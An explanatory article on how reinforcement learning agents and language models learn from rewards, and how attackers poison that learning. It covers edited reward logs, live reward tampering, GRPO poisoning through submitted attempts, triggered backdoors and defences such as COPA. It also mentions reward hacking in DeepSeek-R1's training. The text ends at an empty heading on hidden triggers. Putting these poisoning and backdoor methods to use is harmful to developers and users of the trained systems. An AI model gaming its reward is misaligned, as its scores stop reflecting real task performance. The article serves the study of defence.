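# How reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and how attackers can manipulate their training data

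## How an agent learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving a score for what it does. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and recommender systems. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to make their models better at mathematics, programming and using software tools. The learner has to discover which actions score well, without a list of correct ones, and its attempts produce most of its training data. Anyone who can alter the scores, the tasks or the world in which the learner acts can therefore change what it learns without direct access to the learner. Researchers call this data poisoning, and how well it works depends on the rule the learner uses to adjust its behaviour in response to scores.

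### The loop of action and reward

The learning system is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. For example, the agent could be a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The robot starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right each turn. Square 1 holds a prize of 2 points, and square 5 holds a prize of 10. Reaching either prize ends the attempt, and all other moves score nothing.

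The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its action is a move left or right. After each action, the environment returns the next state and a reward, a single number (here 0, 2 or 10). The step from one state to the next is called a transition. The robot keeps moving until it reaches a prize. One complete run is an attempt, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) uses the standard notation for such an environment, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. This holds in the corridor because how the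 robot reached square 3 doesn't affect what happens next. The agent usually knows neither P nor R in advance and has to learn from the transitions it experiences.

By convention, the reward is part of the environment, even when the machine running the agent also computes it, because an agent that could set its own reward could score well without doing the task. This matters for security because a standard agent receives its reward as a number from outside and has no other source to check it against.

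The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in state s. An untrained robot might go left or right with probability one half each. Training changes these probabilities so as to increase the return, the total reward over an attempt, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going left from square 2 has a return of 2, while going right three times has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so right is better. With γ = 0.4, the return for going right falls to 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so left is better. The best policy therefore depends on the designer's choice of γ as well as on the rewards.

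Suppose the robot's first attempt happens to go left and earns 2 points. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it will keep going left and never find the 10. Agents therefore need exploration, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one with the highest estimate. A common method is to act at random one time in ten and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Too much exploration, however, wastes attempts on actions that have already earned low rewards.

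Because the agent explores, its training data also depend on its current policy. Sun and colleagues describe training as a series of rounds in which the agent collects states, actions and rewards with its current policy, updates the policy, and uses the new one to collect the next batch. Tampering in one round therefore affects what the agent sees in later rounds. If someone subtracts 5 points the first few times the robot enters square 3, the robot will mostly avoid that square and so collect little of the accurate data that could correct the mistake. However, an attacker cannot examine the whole training set beforehand to choose the best places to tamper with it, because the data of future rounds do not exist yet.

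### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest rules for learning from this loop. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each transition it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

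Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. Max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′, or zero if the attempt has ended. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of what the action was worth, based on one real reward and the agent's existing estimate for the next state. The whole bracket is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

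In this example, every estimate starts at zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot moves right at every step in four successive attempts, and its estimates for moving right change as follows.

| After attempt | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the long run | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On its first attempt, the robot learns only about the last move before the prize. With each further attempt, the max term passes that information back one square. After four attempts, the estimate for going right from the start is 2.53, which already exceeds the highest possible estimate for going left, 2.

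The table also shows what a false reward does. If the robot receives 9 points on square 1 instead of 2, the estimate for going left rises towards 9, above the 8.1 for going right, and the robot learns to take the small prize. It does this even though the 10-point prize is still available and the learning rule has worked as designed. A false reward near square 5 would spread further, because the max term passes it back to squares 4, 3 and 2.

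A table of estimates is practical only when there are few states. For a video game, where every possible screen is a state, engineers replace the table with a neural network that estimates Q from the image. Google DeepMind reported in 2015 that such a "deep Q-network" played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional games tester. The program stored past transitions and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. A corrupted transition in the store can be used in many updates.

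### Language models that learn by trial and error

Another family of methods, policy gradient methods, directly raises the policy's probabilities for actions that led to good outcomes and lowers them for the rest. Language model training works this way. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the task plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. An attempt is a complete response, and in most set-ups the reward arrives once, at the end.

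A high score may only mean that the question was easy, so training needs a baseline, an expected score to compare it with. The usual method for language models, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), predicts the baseline with an extra neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative that needs fewer computing resources, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model tries the same task several times, and the average score of the group becomes the baseline. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO "the workhorse" for training on tasks with checkable answers.

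For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses the same convention, dividing the sum of squares by the number of attempts, G. Software that divides by G − 1 gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, which rank the attempts in the same order.

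A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If one attempt in sixteen is correct, the same formula gives it +3.87. If three attempts in four are correct, each gets only +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. An attempt that succeeds where the others fail therefore has a strong effect on the model, which is useful when the success is genuine.

If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of GRPO that appears when tasks are too easy or too hard for the model, or when its attempts have become too similar. For the same reason, an outsider who wants to influence training through the scores has to create a difference within a group. Adding the same bonus to every attempt raises the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

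GRPO divides each token's probability under the model being updated by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the model to increase the result. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Clipping removes the gain from moving a probability far from its old value in one update. A penalty with weight β grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, which discourages large changes in behaviour whatever the scores are. This penalty is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, many implementations set β to zero.

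Each attempt has a single advantage, which applies to every token in that attempt. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) identifies this as the root of GRPO's vulnerability to poisoning. If the correct solution in the example contains an irrelevant remark, the remark gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step of the calculation. In training without poisoned data, such accidents mostly cancel out. The four advantages add up to zero, so a phrase that occurs in all four attempts is reinforced and discouraged by roughly equal amounts. Over many tasks, an irrelevant phrase is also about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. But if a phrase reliably accompanies success, nothing offsets its positive advantages, and the model learns the phrase along with the mathematics.

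Finer scoring helps only partly. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. But Blagoev and colleagues point out that even step-by-step rewards depend on particular features of a solution, not on the meaning of every word, so a solution can still contain extra content.

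Training produces too many attempts for people to inspect by hand. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The developers supplied the training questions and a way to check the final answers, but the model generated all the solutions itself.

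### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and it scores the agent's attempts during training. Annotators never see most of these attempts, but an error in their data still affects how the reward model scores them.

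Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a stored correct answer. For code, it compiles the submission and runs test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received equally weighted rewards for accuracy and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

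Many training pipelines combine rule-based rewards with preference-based ones. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, learned mathematics and programming from rule-based rewards and general helpfulness from a reward model that DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. The preferences came from DeepSeek's earlier model V3 rather than from people. The developers ran V3 four times on each pair and averaged the results. They did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because long training against such a model can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent finds responses that score well without being good. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

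GRPO and RLVR are easy to confuse because they often appear together. GRPO is a rule for turning scores into updates, and RLVR is a way of obtaining those scores. GRPO can also use scores from a trained reward model, as *DeepSeekMath* did, and as DeepSeek-R1 did for general questions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction, because it needs no reward model and hence no preference labels. This is right for GRPO with rule-based rewards but too broad for GRPO in general. Even a pipeline without preference labels still has to get its tasks, stored answers and test cases from somewhere.

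### Supervised learning and the vocabulary of poisoning

Supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the system should give. For language models, the usual form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce responses that people or other models wrote in advance. The robot could also learn this way from a log of an expert's moves, which is called behaviour cloning. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on attacks during training, shows that an attacker can then simply replace the logged action in each state with the one they want, and the learner will copy it. Most reinforcement learning agents do not copy logged actions, so an attacker has to make the desired behaviour earn more reward, or appear to.

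Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. An evasion attack, by contrast, fools a finished system with a crafted input and leaves the system unchanged. In supervised learning the attacker poisons the examples, while in reinforcement learning they can poison any signal that passes between agent and environment. Sun and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that observes a user (the state), recommends an item (the action) and registers a click (the reward). An attacker could fake a click or block a real one. They could also raise a teenager's recorded age, which might lead to unsuitable recommendations, or add an extra item to the list. The attack may be non-targeted, so that the agent simply performs badly, or targeted, so that it learns a particular policy.

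A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers such as faint changes to an image, visual patterns, particular words or sentences, and even a style of writing. For example, the robot might learn to go right when a lamp in the corridor is off, as it normally is, and left when the lamp is on. The robot will pass any test run with the lamp off. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* defines a backdoored policy as one that matches the best policy in every state that normally occurs and does badly in the trigger states. The attacker therefore plants the behaviour during training and sets it off after deployment.

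Experiments often report two numbers, the attack success rate and the poisoning rate. The attack success rate is how often the trained system shows the attacker's behaviour when researchers test for it. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, but in reinforcement learning researchers measure it in different ways. Sun and colleagues set one limit on the number of training rounds in which the attacker may interfere and another on the size of the change within a round. Blagoev and colleagues count the share of attempts that malicious machines contribute. Poisoning 1% of transitions and poisoning 1% of tasks differ in difficulty for an attacker, so a direct comparison of the two rates means little.

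A threat model states what the attacker can see and change, and what they want. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows the learner's model, and a "black-box" attacker has to guess it. A claim about safety holds only within the threat model it assumes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* assumes one central training pipeline on trusted computers and explicitly excludes the case in which strangers' machines produce the attempts. Blagoev and colleagues study that case and succeed in poisoning GRPO. The two results are compatible because they assume different threat models.

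### Where outside data enters

How realistic an attack is depends on who can reach the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes later training stages from pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from text gathered largely from the web. Anyone can put a page on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access that ordinary web users lack. This seems sound as a rule of thumb, but some data for later stages also comes from outside the developer. The prompts for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, for example, came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) lists public datasets and crowdsourced annotations among the sources of training data that others have shown can be poisoned. It adds that training environments for agents routinely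 give the model a network connection and a command line, with little monitoring of what it does with them. The attacker it studies tampers with the model before reinforcement learning and has no direct access to the reinforcement learning data, the reward function or the training loop.

Companies now sell training environments to AI laboratories. Barber and Denain, in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, call environments central to how leading laboratories train their models, and cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build environments themselves, but that the work is large enough to create demand for specialist suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* names more than half a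 dozen such firms, whose products let agents practise in settings modelled on Slack, Salesforce or Gmail. A laboratory that buys an environment may get the tasks, the simulated world and the scoring program from the same outside company.

Attackers can also tamper with stored records. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from logged transitions without acting during training, so whoever holds the log can edit the rewards before training starts. Attackers can also corrupt records as they are collected. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) simulated a compromised environment in which a strong "teacher" model encountered planted instructions while its attempts were being logged for a smaller model to copy. Some of the corrupted records got past two layers of filtering by other models. The smaller model learned the planted weakness but also outperformed the untainted baseline on its ordinary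 tasks, which made the corrupted data look good. The smaller model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, but logs for offline reinforcement learning can be corrupted during collection in the same way.

Attempts can also come from other people's computers. GRPO suits this because the machines need to exchange only text. In Blagoev and colleagues' set-up, every participant has the tasks and the scoring program, and scores incoming attempts locally. A dishonest participant cannot change anyone's scores but can choose what to submit. Researchers have attacked each of the entry points below in experiments.

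| Entry point | What comes in | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions and coding problems, with stored answers or test cases | The developer makes the selection, often from public datasets, users' prompts or a supplier's collection |
| Rewards | The score for an action or an attempt | The developer or the environment's supplier, through a scoring program; in a recommender system, the users who click |
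| Human judgements | Comparisons and ratings that train a reward model | Crowdsourced annotators and users; the developer decides which judgements to keep |
| Simulator | The next state after each action | The developer, or the outside company that built the environment |
| Stored records | Logged transitions or complete attempts from earlier systems, people or stronger models | Whoever collected the log and whoever hosts it |
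| Attempts made by other machines | Finished responses that enter the group for scoring | The operators of those machines, who may be strangers to the developer |
| Tools | Web pages, search results, program output and replies from other services | The operators of the sites and services; the developer decides which of them the agent can reach |

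## False rewards in a live training run and in stored records

An attacker can falsify the rewards in a stored log or intercept them on their way to an agent that is still training. Most of the theory dates from 2019 to 2022. It covers problems small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state and action, because researchers can calculate how large a change the attacker needs in those cases.

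### Editing a log

A log is the easier target, because the attacker can plan every edit in advance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a learner that builds a model of the environment from the log. For each action in each state, it estimates the probability of each next state from how often that state followed in the log, and the reward from the average of the recorded rewards. It then calculates the best policy for this model. The attacker has read the log, knows how the learner works and may change any recorded reward, but does not change the states or actions.

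The attacker also has a target policy, written π†, which names the action they want in each state. They look for the smallest edit that makes the learner adopt it:

minimise ‖r′ − r‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here r is the list of recorded rewards, r′ is the edited list, and ‖r′ − r‖ is the size of the difference between them. Q(s, a) is the return the learner will calculate from the edited log for taking action a in state s and following π† afterwards. The margin ε ensures that no other policy ties with the target policy for the highest return.

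This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least. A solution exists for every target policy. If each target action has a value of ε and every other action has a value of 0, the rewards that produce these values are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. Any policy, however harmful, is therefore the best policy for some set of rewards, so the attacker never needs to alter anything else in the log.

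The edits can also be far from the decision they change. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in state 1. Going left ends the task with a reward of 1. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, where every reward is 0. Under the unedited log, going left has a value of 1 and going right has a value of 0.

The attacker now adds a small amount d to every reward recorded in state 2. Staying there appears to be worth d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d. Going right reaches state 2 one step later, so it appears to be worth 0.9 × 10d = 9d. If d exceeds 1/9, or about 0.111, the learner goes right. With d = 0.12, it expects a return of 1.08 but earns nothing. The rewards recorded in state 1, where the agent makes the wrong choice, are all correct, so auditing them would not reveal the attack.

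The edit can be small because the learner adds it up over many future steps. A learner that gives future rewards more weight is easier to mislead. With a discount factor of 0.99, going right is worth 99d, so a d above about 0.01 is enough to mislead the learner.

Whether this attack counts as small depends on how the attacker measures the changes. If the log holds 20 records from state 2 and a single record of going right, the small edits add up to about 2.2, while raising that single reward by just over 1 would have the same effect. Ma and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the attacker. An attacker who minimises the total change can often succeed by altering a small fraction of the records, while minimising the largest single change leads to small edits across many records.

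Ma and colleagues prove that the smallest successful attack, measured by its largest single change, lies between (1 − γ)g/2 and (1 + γ)g/2. Here g is the largest shortfall the attacker has to make up, where a shortfall is how far the target action falls behind the best alternative in the honest data, plus the margin. In the two-state example, g is 1 if the margin is negligible, so the range runs from 0.05 to 0.95. If the end of the task is also a state with recorded rewards of 0, the attacker can reach the lower end by subtracting d from every reward on the left and adding d to every reward on the right. Left is then worth 1 − 10d and right is worth 10d, and the two are equal when d = 0.05.

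The direction of the edits matters as much as their size. In the simplest experiment, an agent with two states earned 1 for staying where it was and 0 for moving. The attack swapped these rewards, and the agent learned to move. For comparison, the researchers applied reward shaping, a standard technique for speeding up learning, to the same data, which changed the rewards to 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Both methods changed each of the four recorded rewards by 1, but shaping lowered them all, so the agent still chose to stay.

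In larger tests, the edits were small compared with the original rewards when both were measured by the square root of the sum of squares. The edits came to 2.64 against 21.61 in one grid world and 0.38 against 11.09 in another. In a vehicle simulation with 400 records, they came to 0.73 against 112.94, or less than 1%, and the vehicle drove to a destination one unit away from the correct one. The attacker in these tests had the whole log and knew exactly how the learner would use it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a later paper about attacks on the range of decision sequences that a log covers.

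### Changing rewards while the agent learns

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker placed between the environment and a Q-learning agent during live training. At every step, the attacker sees the state, the action, the reward and the agent's current table of estimates, and can then raise or lower the reward by at most Δ.

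If Δ is small enough, no attack can work. An attacker who adds Δ at every step raises the agent's estimates by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ), and no other sequence of changes can raise them further. To reverse a choice, the attacker has to pull the better action down and push the worse one up, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Let g now stand for the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. The agent eventually learns the correct policy if

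Δ < (1 − γ)g / 2

An attack always works above a higher limit, which is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to close. The proof constructs a false set of rewards that makes the target policy the best one, much as in the attack on a log, and shows that Q-learning will converge on that policy. If the same gap sets both limits, the upper limit is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, or 19 times with a discount factor of 0.9.

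The researchers calculated these limits for a row of five squares, with a reward of 1 at the right end and a penalty of 0.1 for every move. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it stood on the leftmost square. That mistake wastes only one move, so the gap the attacker had to close was about 0.139. The lower limit was 0.0069 and the upper limit was 0.132.

Between the limits, the theory does not determine whether an attack can succeed. In the experiments, every attack succeeded with changes of at most 0.1, so the upper limit is higher than it needs to be. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) addresses the question of an exact boundary for linear Markov decision processes, a class of environments that can have very many states but have a simple mathematical structure.

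Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lower limit that designers should choose rewards that separate good actions from bad ones by a wide margin. But the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks over time in a particular way. The researchers' own experiments did not meet the second condition, because they used a constant learning rate of 0.9. The guarantee also covers only the policy that the agent eventually learns, so an attacker may still do harm before then.

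### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the attacker changes the reward by the same preset amount whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state. In an adaptive attack, the change also depends on the agent's current estimate of each action's value. Both can succeed, but the time they need can differ enormously, because an attacker can only falsify rewards for actions the agent actually takes.

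In the row of squares, the attacker can't teach the agent anything at the left end until the agent gets there. An agent that already prefers to go right moves at random one time in ten, and half of these random moves go left, so it goes left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95. The expected wait until it reaches the left end grows exponentially, by a factor of about 19 with each extra square, and a fixed attack may have to wait that long.

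An adaptive attacker can lead the agent there. They first raise the reward for going left until the agent prefers it. When the agent reaches the far end, they teach it to walk into the wall, and then they restore the preference for going right in the other squares. They follow this order because an agent that first learned to go right on the second square would hardly ever get past it to the end of the row.

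Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can succeed in a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the number grows like a fixed power of the number of states, such as its square. The proof covers grid worlds and similar environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other reasonably quickly. The attacker can target only a few states, because the bound on steps grows exponentially with the number of targets. The attacker must also be able to make changes as large as the method requires. In the row of five squares, this meant a limit of 1, equal to the prize.

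The researchers then counted how many of 100,000 training steps the agent spent with estimates that did not match the target policy. The count was 9,430 under a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 and about 30 under the adaptive attack with a limit of 1. It fell to 13 when the researchers also used reinforcement learning to improve the attacker. The larger limit does not explain most of this difference, because even the best fixed attack they found improved only a little when they raised its limit. With a limit of 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones, so knowing the agent's estimates helps only an attacker who can make large changes.

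### Attacks on neural networks with less knowledge

An attacker who can read the agent's estimates at every step has more access than most outsiders would. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) studied attacks on neural-network agents by an attacker with much less access. This attacker sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the learning algorithm or the rules of the environment, and has little computing power. The attacker's aim is also easier to achieve, because any kind of bad performance by the agent will do.

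Before training, the attacker chooses an arbitrary policy that lists one action for each state. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent takes the listed action or one close to it. The agent learns to avoid these actions, even in states where the listed action is the right one. In the "action inducing" attack, the attacker subtracts the same amount whenever the agent takes any other action, so the agent learns to follow the arbitrary policy.

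Which version works better depends on the task. In a maze with narrow passages, a single forbidden turn may close the only way out. In an open space, the agent can walk around a forbidden direction, so evasion does little harm and making the agent wander is more effective.

Both attacks need few false rewards because an agent that has learned to avoid the penalised actions no longer triggers the penalty. In one of the test tasks, agents rarely took these actions after the first few rounds of training.

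Penalties at random moments are much less effective. If all attempts last equally long, random penalties lower every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, just as adding the same bonus to every attempt in a GRPO group does.

Xu and colleagues tested four simple control tasks and four simulated robots with six learning algorithms, including PPO, and ran each experiment ten times. They recorded the best policy the agent reached during training, which is a strict test for an attacker. The table gives average scores for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained with the TD3 algorithm. Its average score without an attack was 3,502.

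| Share of steps with a false reward | Penalties at random times | Action evasion | Action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

One per cent here means 6,000 of 600,000 training steps. With another algorithm, SAC, the score fell from 3,496 to 2,220 when the attacker used action evasion on 1% of steps, and to 55 at 2%. Some combinations of algorithm and task were less affected. For example, the attacks did little to an agent learning to land a simulated spacecraft with one variant of the deep Q-network, possibly because it learned less efficiently than the attacks' designers assumed.

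The percentages are small, but the individual changes are large. Each false reward for Hopper was 25 lower than the true one, while the best and worst possible average rewards per step differ by about 4. The researchers chose such a large value because smaller ones might not affect learning. A developer who knows the normal range of rewards could probably flag penalties of this size, and would in any case notice that the robot can't hop. The experiment shows that a few false rewards can ruin training, but not that an attacker could do so unnoticed.

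Xu and colleagues also tested a cruder attack, which reverses the sign of every reward until the attacker reaches the limit on changes. With 1% of steps altered, agents trained with TD3 and SAC still scored 3,157 and 3,521 on Hopper. Earlier researchers had used this attack to test an algorithm designed to resist corruption. An algorithm that passes such a test may still fail against a better attack that alters the same number of rewards or fewer.

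Xu and colleagues' attacks are fixed in Zhang's sense, yet they take effect early in training, probably because the attackers have different aims. Zhang's attacker wants the agent to take a particular action in a particular state, which may be remote, so the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach it. Xu's attacker only wants to do damage and can do it in whatever states the agent visits.

An attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy can also start without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) adapts Ma and colleagues' optimisation so that the attacker learns from the same transitions as the agent and adjusts the false rewards after every batch. The attacker also replaces some of the recorded next states. The attacker does not need to know which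 learning algorithm the agent uses, but does need to know which next states are possible after each action.

In the one maze that Li and colleagues tested, the agent learned to go down at the first square, through cells that carry a penalty, instead of taking the better route to the right. It ended up valuing the move down 1.0 higher than the move right, which was the margin the attacker had set. But the environment in this test supplied a transition for every state and action in every round. This removes the exploration problem that makes fixed attacks slow, so we can't tell from the result how long the method would take with an agent that has to explore for itself. The researchers also leave for future work a proof that the method converges.

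### Planning for the worst case

An agent that receives only false rewards can still use what its designers know about attackers. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker has made the smallest possible change that puts the target policy ahead by a margin ε. Such an attacker stops as soon as the margin reaches ε, so any policy they had to push below the target ends up exactly ε behind it. The agent can use these gaps to work out which true rewards could have led to the ones it received. It then chooses the policy with the best result in the worst of these cases.

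For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, whose rewards appear to be 1.1 and 1.0, and the attacker's margin is 0.1. The smallest attack, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises A's reward and lowers B's by the same amount, x. The true rewards are then 1.1 − x and 1.0 + x, but the agent doesn't know x. Always choosing A could be arbitrarily bad, while always choosing B guarantees at least 1.0. Choosing each half the time gives an average reward of 1.05 whatever x is, and no other policy guarantees more.

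In general, a policy chosen in this way earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the false ones. In a small example with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34. (The caption to this example assigns the −0.42 to the false rewards, but the surrounding argument only makes sense the other way round.)

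The protection lowers the agent's reward when there is no attack. If A really is better by 0.1, the cautious agent earns 1.05 instead of 1.1, because it can't distinguish this case from an attack.

The designers also have to guess an upper limit for the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defence has no effect and the agent adopts the attacker's policy. An attacker who knows the guess can choose a wider margin, although this requires larger changes. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also weakens the defence, because it breaks the exact ties that the agent looks for.

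Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy does better than the attacker's under certain conditions, and that without them it can do worse by any amount. They tested the method on problems with 9 and 18 states and leave large problems for later work. The method also assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that works, which excludes attackers like Xu's, who subtract a large fixed amount even when a smaller one would work.

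### Limiting how much an attacker can corrupt

Other researchers assume only a limit on how much of the training an attacker can corrupt, whatever the attacker's aims. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c of the n rewards recorded for an action are false, the average reward can be wrong by at most c/n. A learner will not be misled if it waits to choose between two actions until their averages differ by more than the false rewards could explain, but it needs more attempts to decide.

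The guarantee weakens as c grows. If c stays fixed, the possible error shrinks towards zero as training continues. But if the attacker corrupts a constant 5% of the rewards, the possible error stays at 0.05 however long training lasts, so the learner can never be sure which of two options is better when they differ by less than that.

Xu and colleagues report that by 2022 researchers had proved such guarantees for learners with a limited number of states and actions. For deep reinforcement learning, they found only one algorithm with a guarantee, which held in a simplified setting under strong assumptions. Its inventors had tested it on neural networks against the sign-reversing attack, which Xu and colleagues showed to be weak.

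For stored records, a method called COPA guarantees that a limited number of altered attempts will not change what the agent does. As Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, describe it, the method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each logged attempt to one of, say, 50 groups. The rule looks only at the attempt itself, so altering one attempt can't move any of the others.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each group.
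3. In each state, the 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one attempt affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. Replacing an attempt counts as two changes, because the old attempt may leave one group and the new one may join another. If 32 policies vote to brake and 18 to accelerate, braking still wins by 26 to 24 after six votes switch to accelerating. The agent will therefore brake despite any six additions or removals, or any three replacements.

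This also works for a developer who has only the altered log. If the vote is 32 to 18 and an attacker has made at most six changes to the log, the clean log would also have produced a majority for braking.

Some decisions have much narrower majorities than others, and an attacker needs to change only the critical ones. In the video game Pong, for example, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the votes from several successive moments. This strengthened the guarantees in Freeway, a game in which the right action usually stays the same for several moments. Counting each moment separately was often better in Breakout and in a driving simulation, where the right action changes more often.

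The researchers also calculate a minimum for the agent's total score. They find every action that the attacker could make the agent take at each step, follow all the resulting paths and take the lowest score. This assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Using more groups generally gave stronger guarantees but left each policy with less data to learn from. The guarantee for individual actions is only that the altered log leads to the same choice as the clean one, even if the clean log would have produced a poor driver.

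COPA's guarantee holds only for a limited number of altered attempts, however much the attacker changes each one. It therefore covers an attacker who can insert a few false records, but not one who can edit the whole log. In the two-state example, adding 0.12 to every reward in state 2 alters every attempt that passes through that state. If these attempts are spread over all 50 groups, the attacker can influence all 50 votes and the guarantee no longer applies, even though each edit is small compared with the true reward of 1.

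## Hidden triggers in game-playing agents

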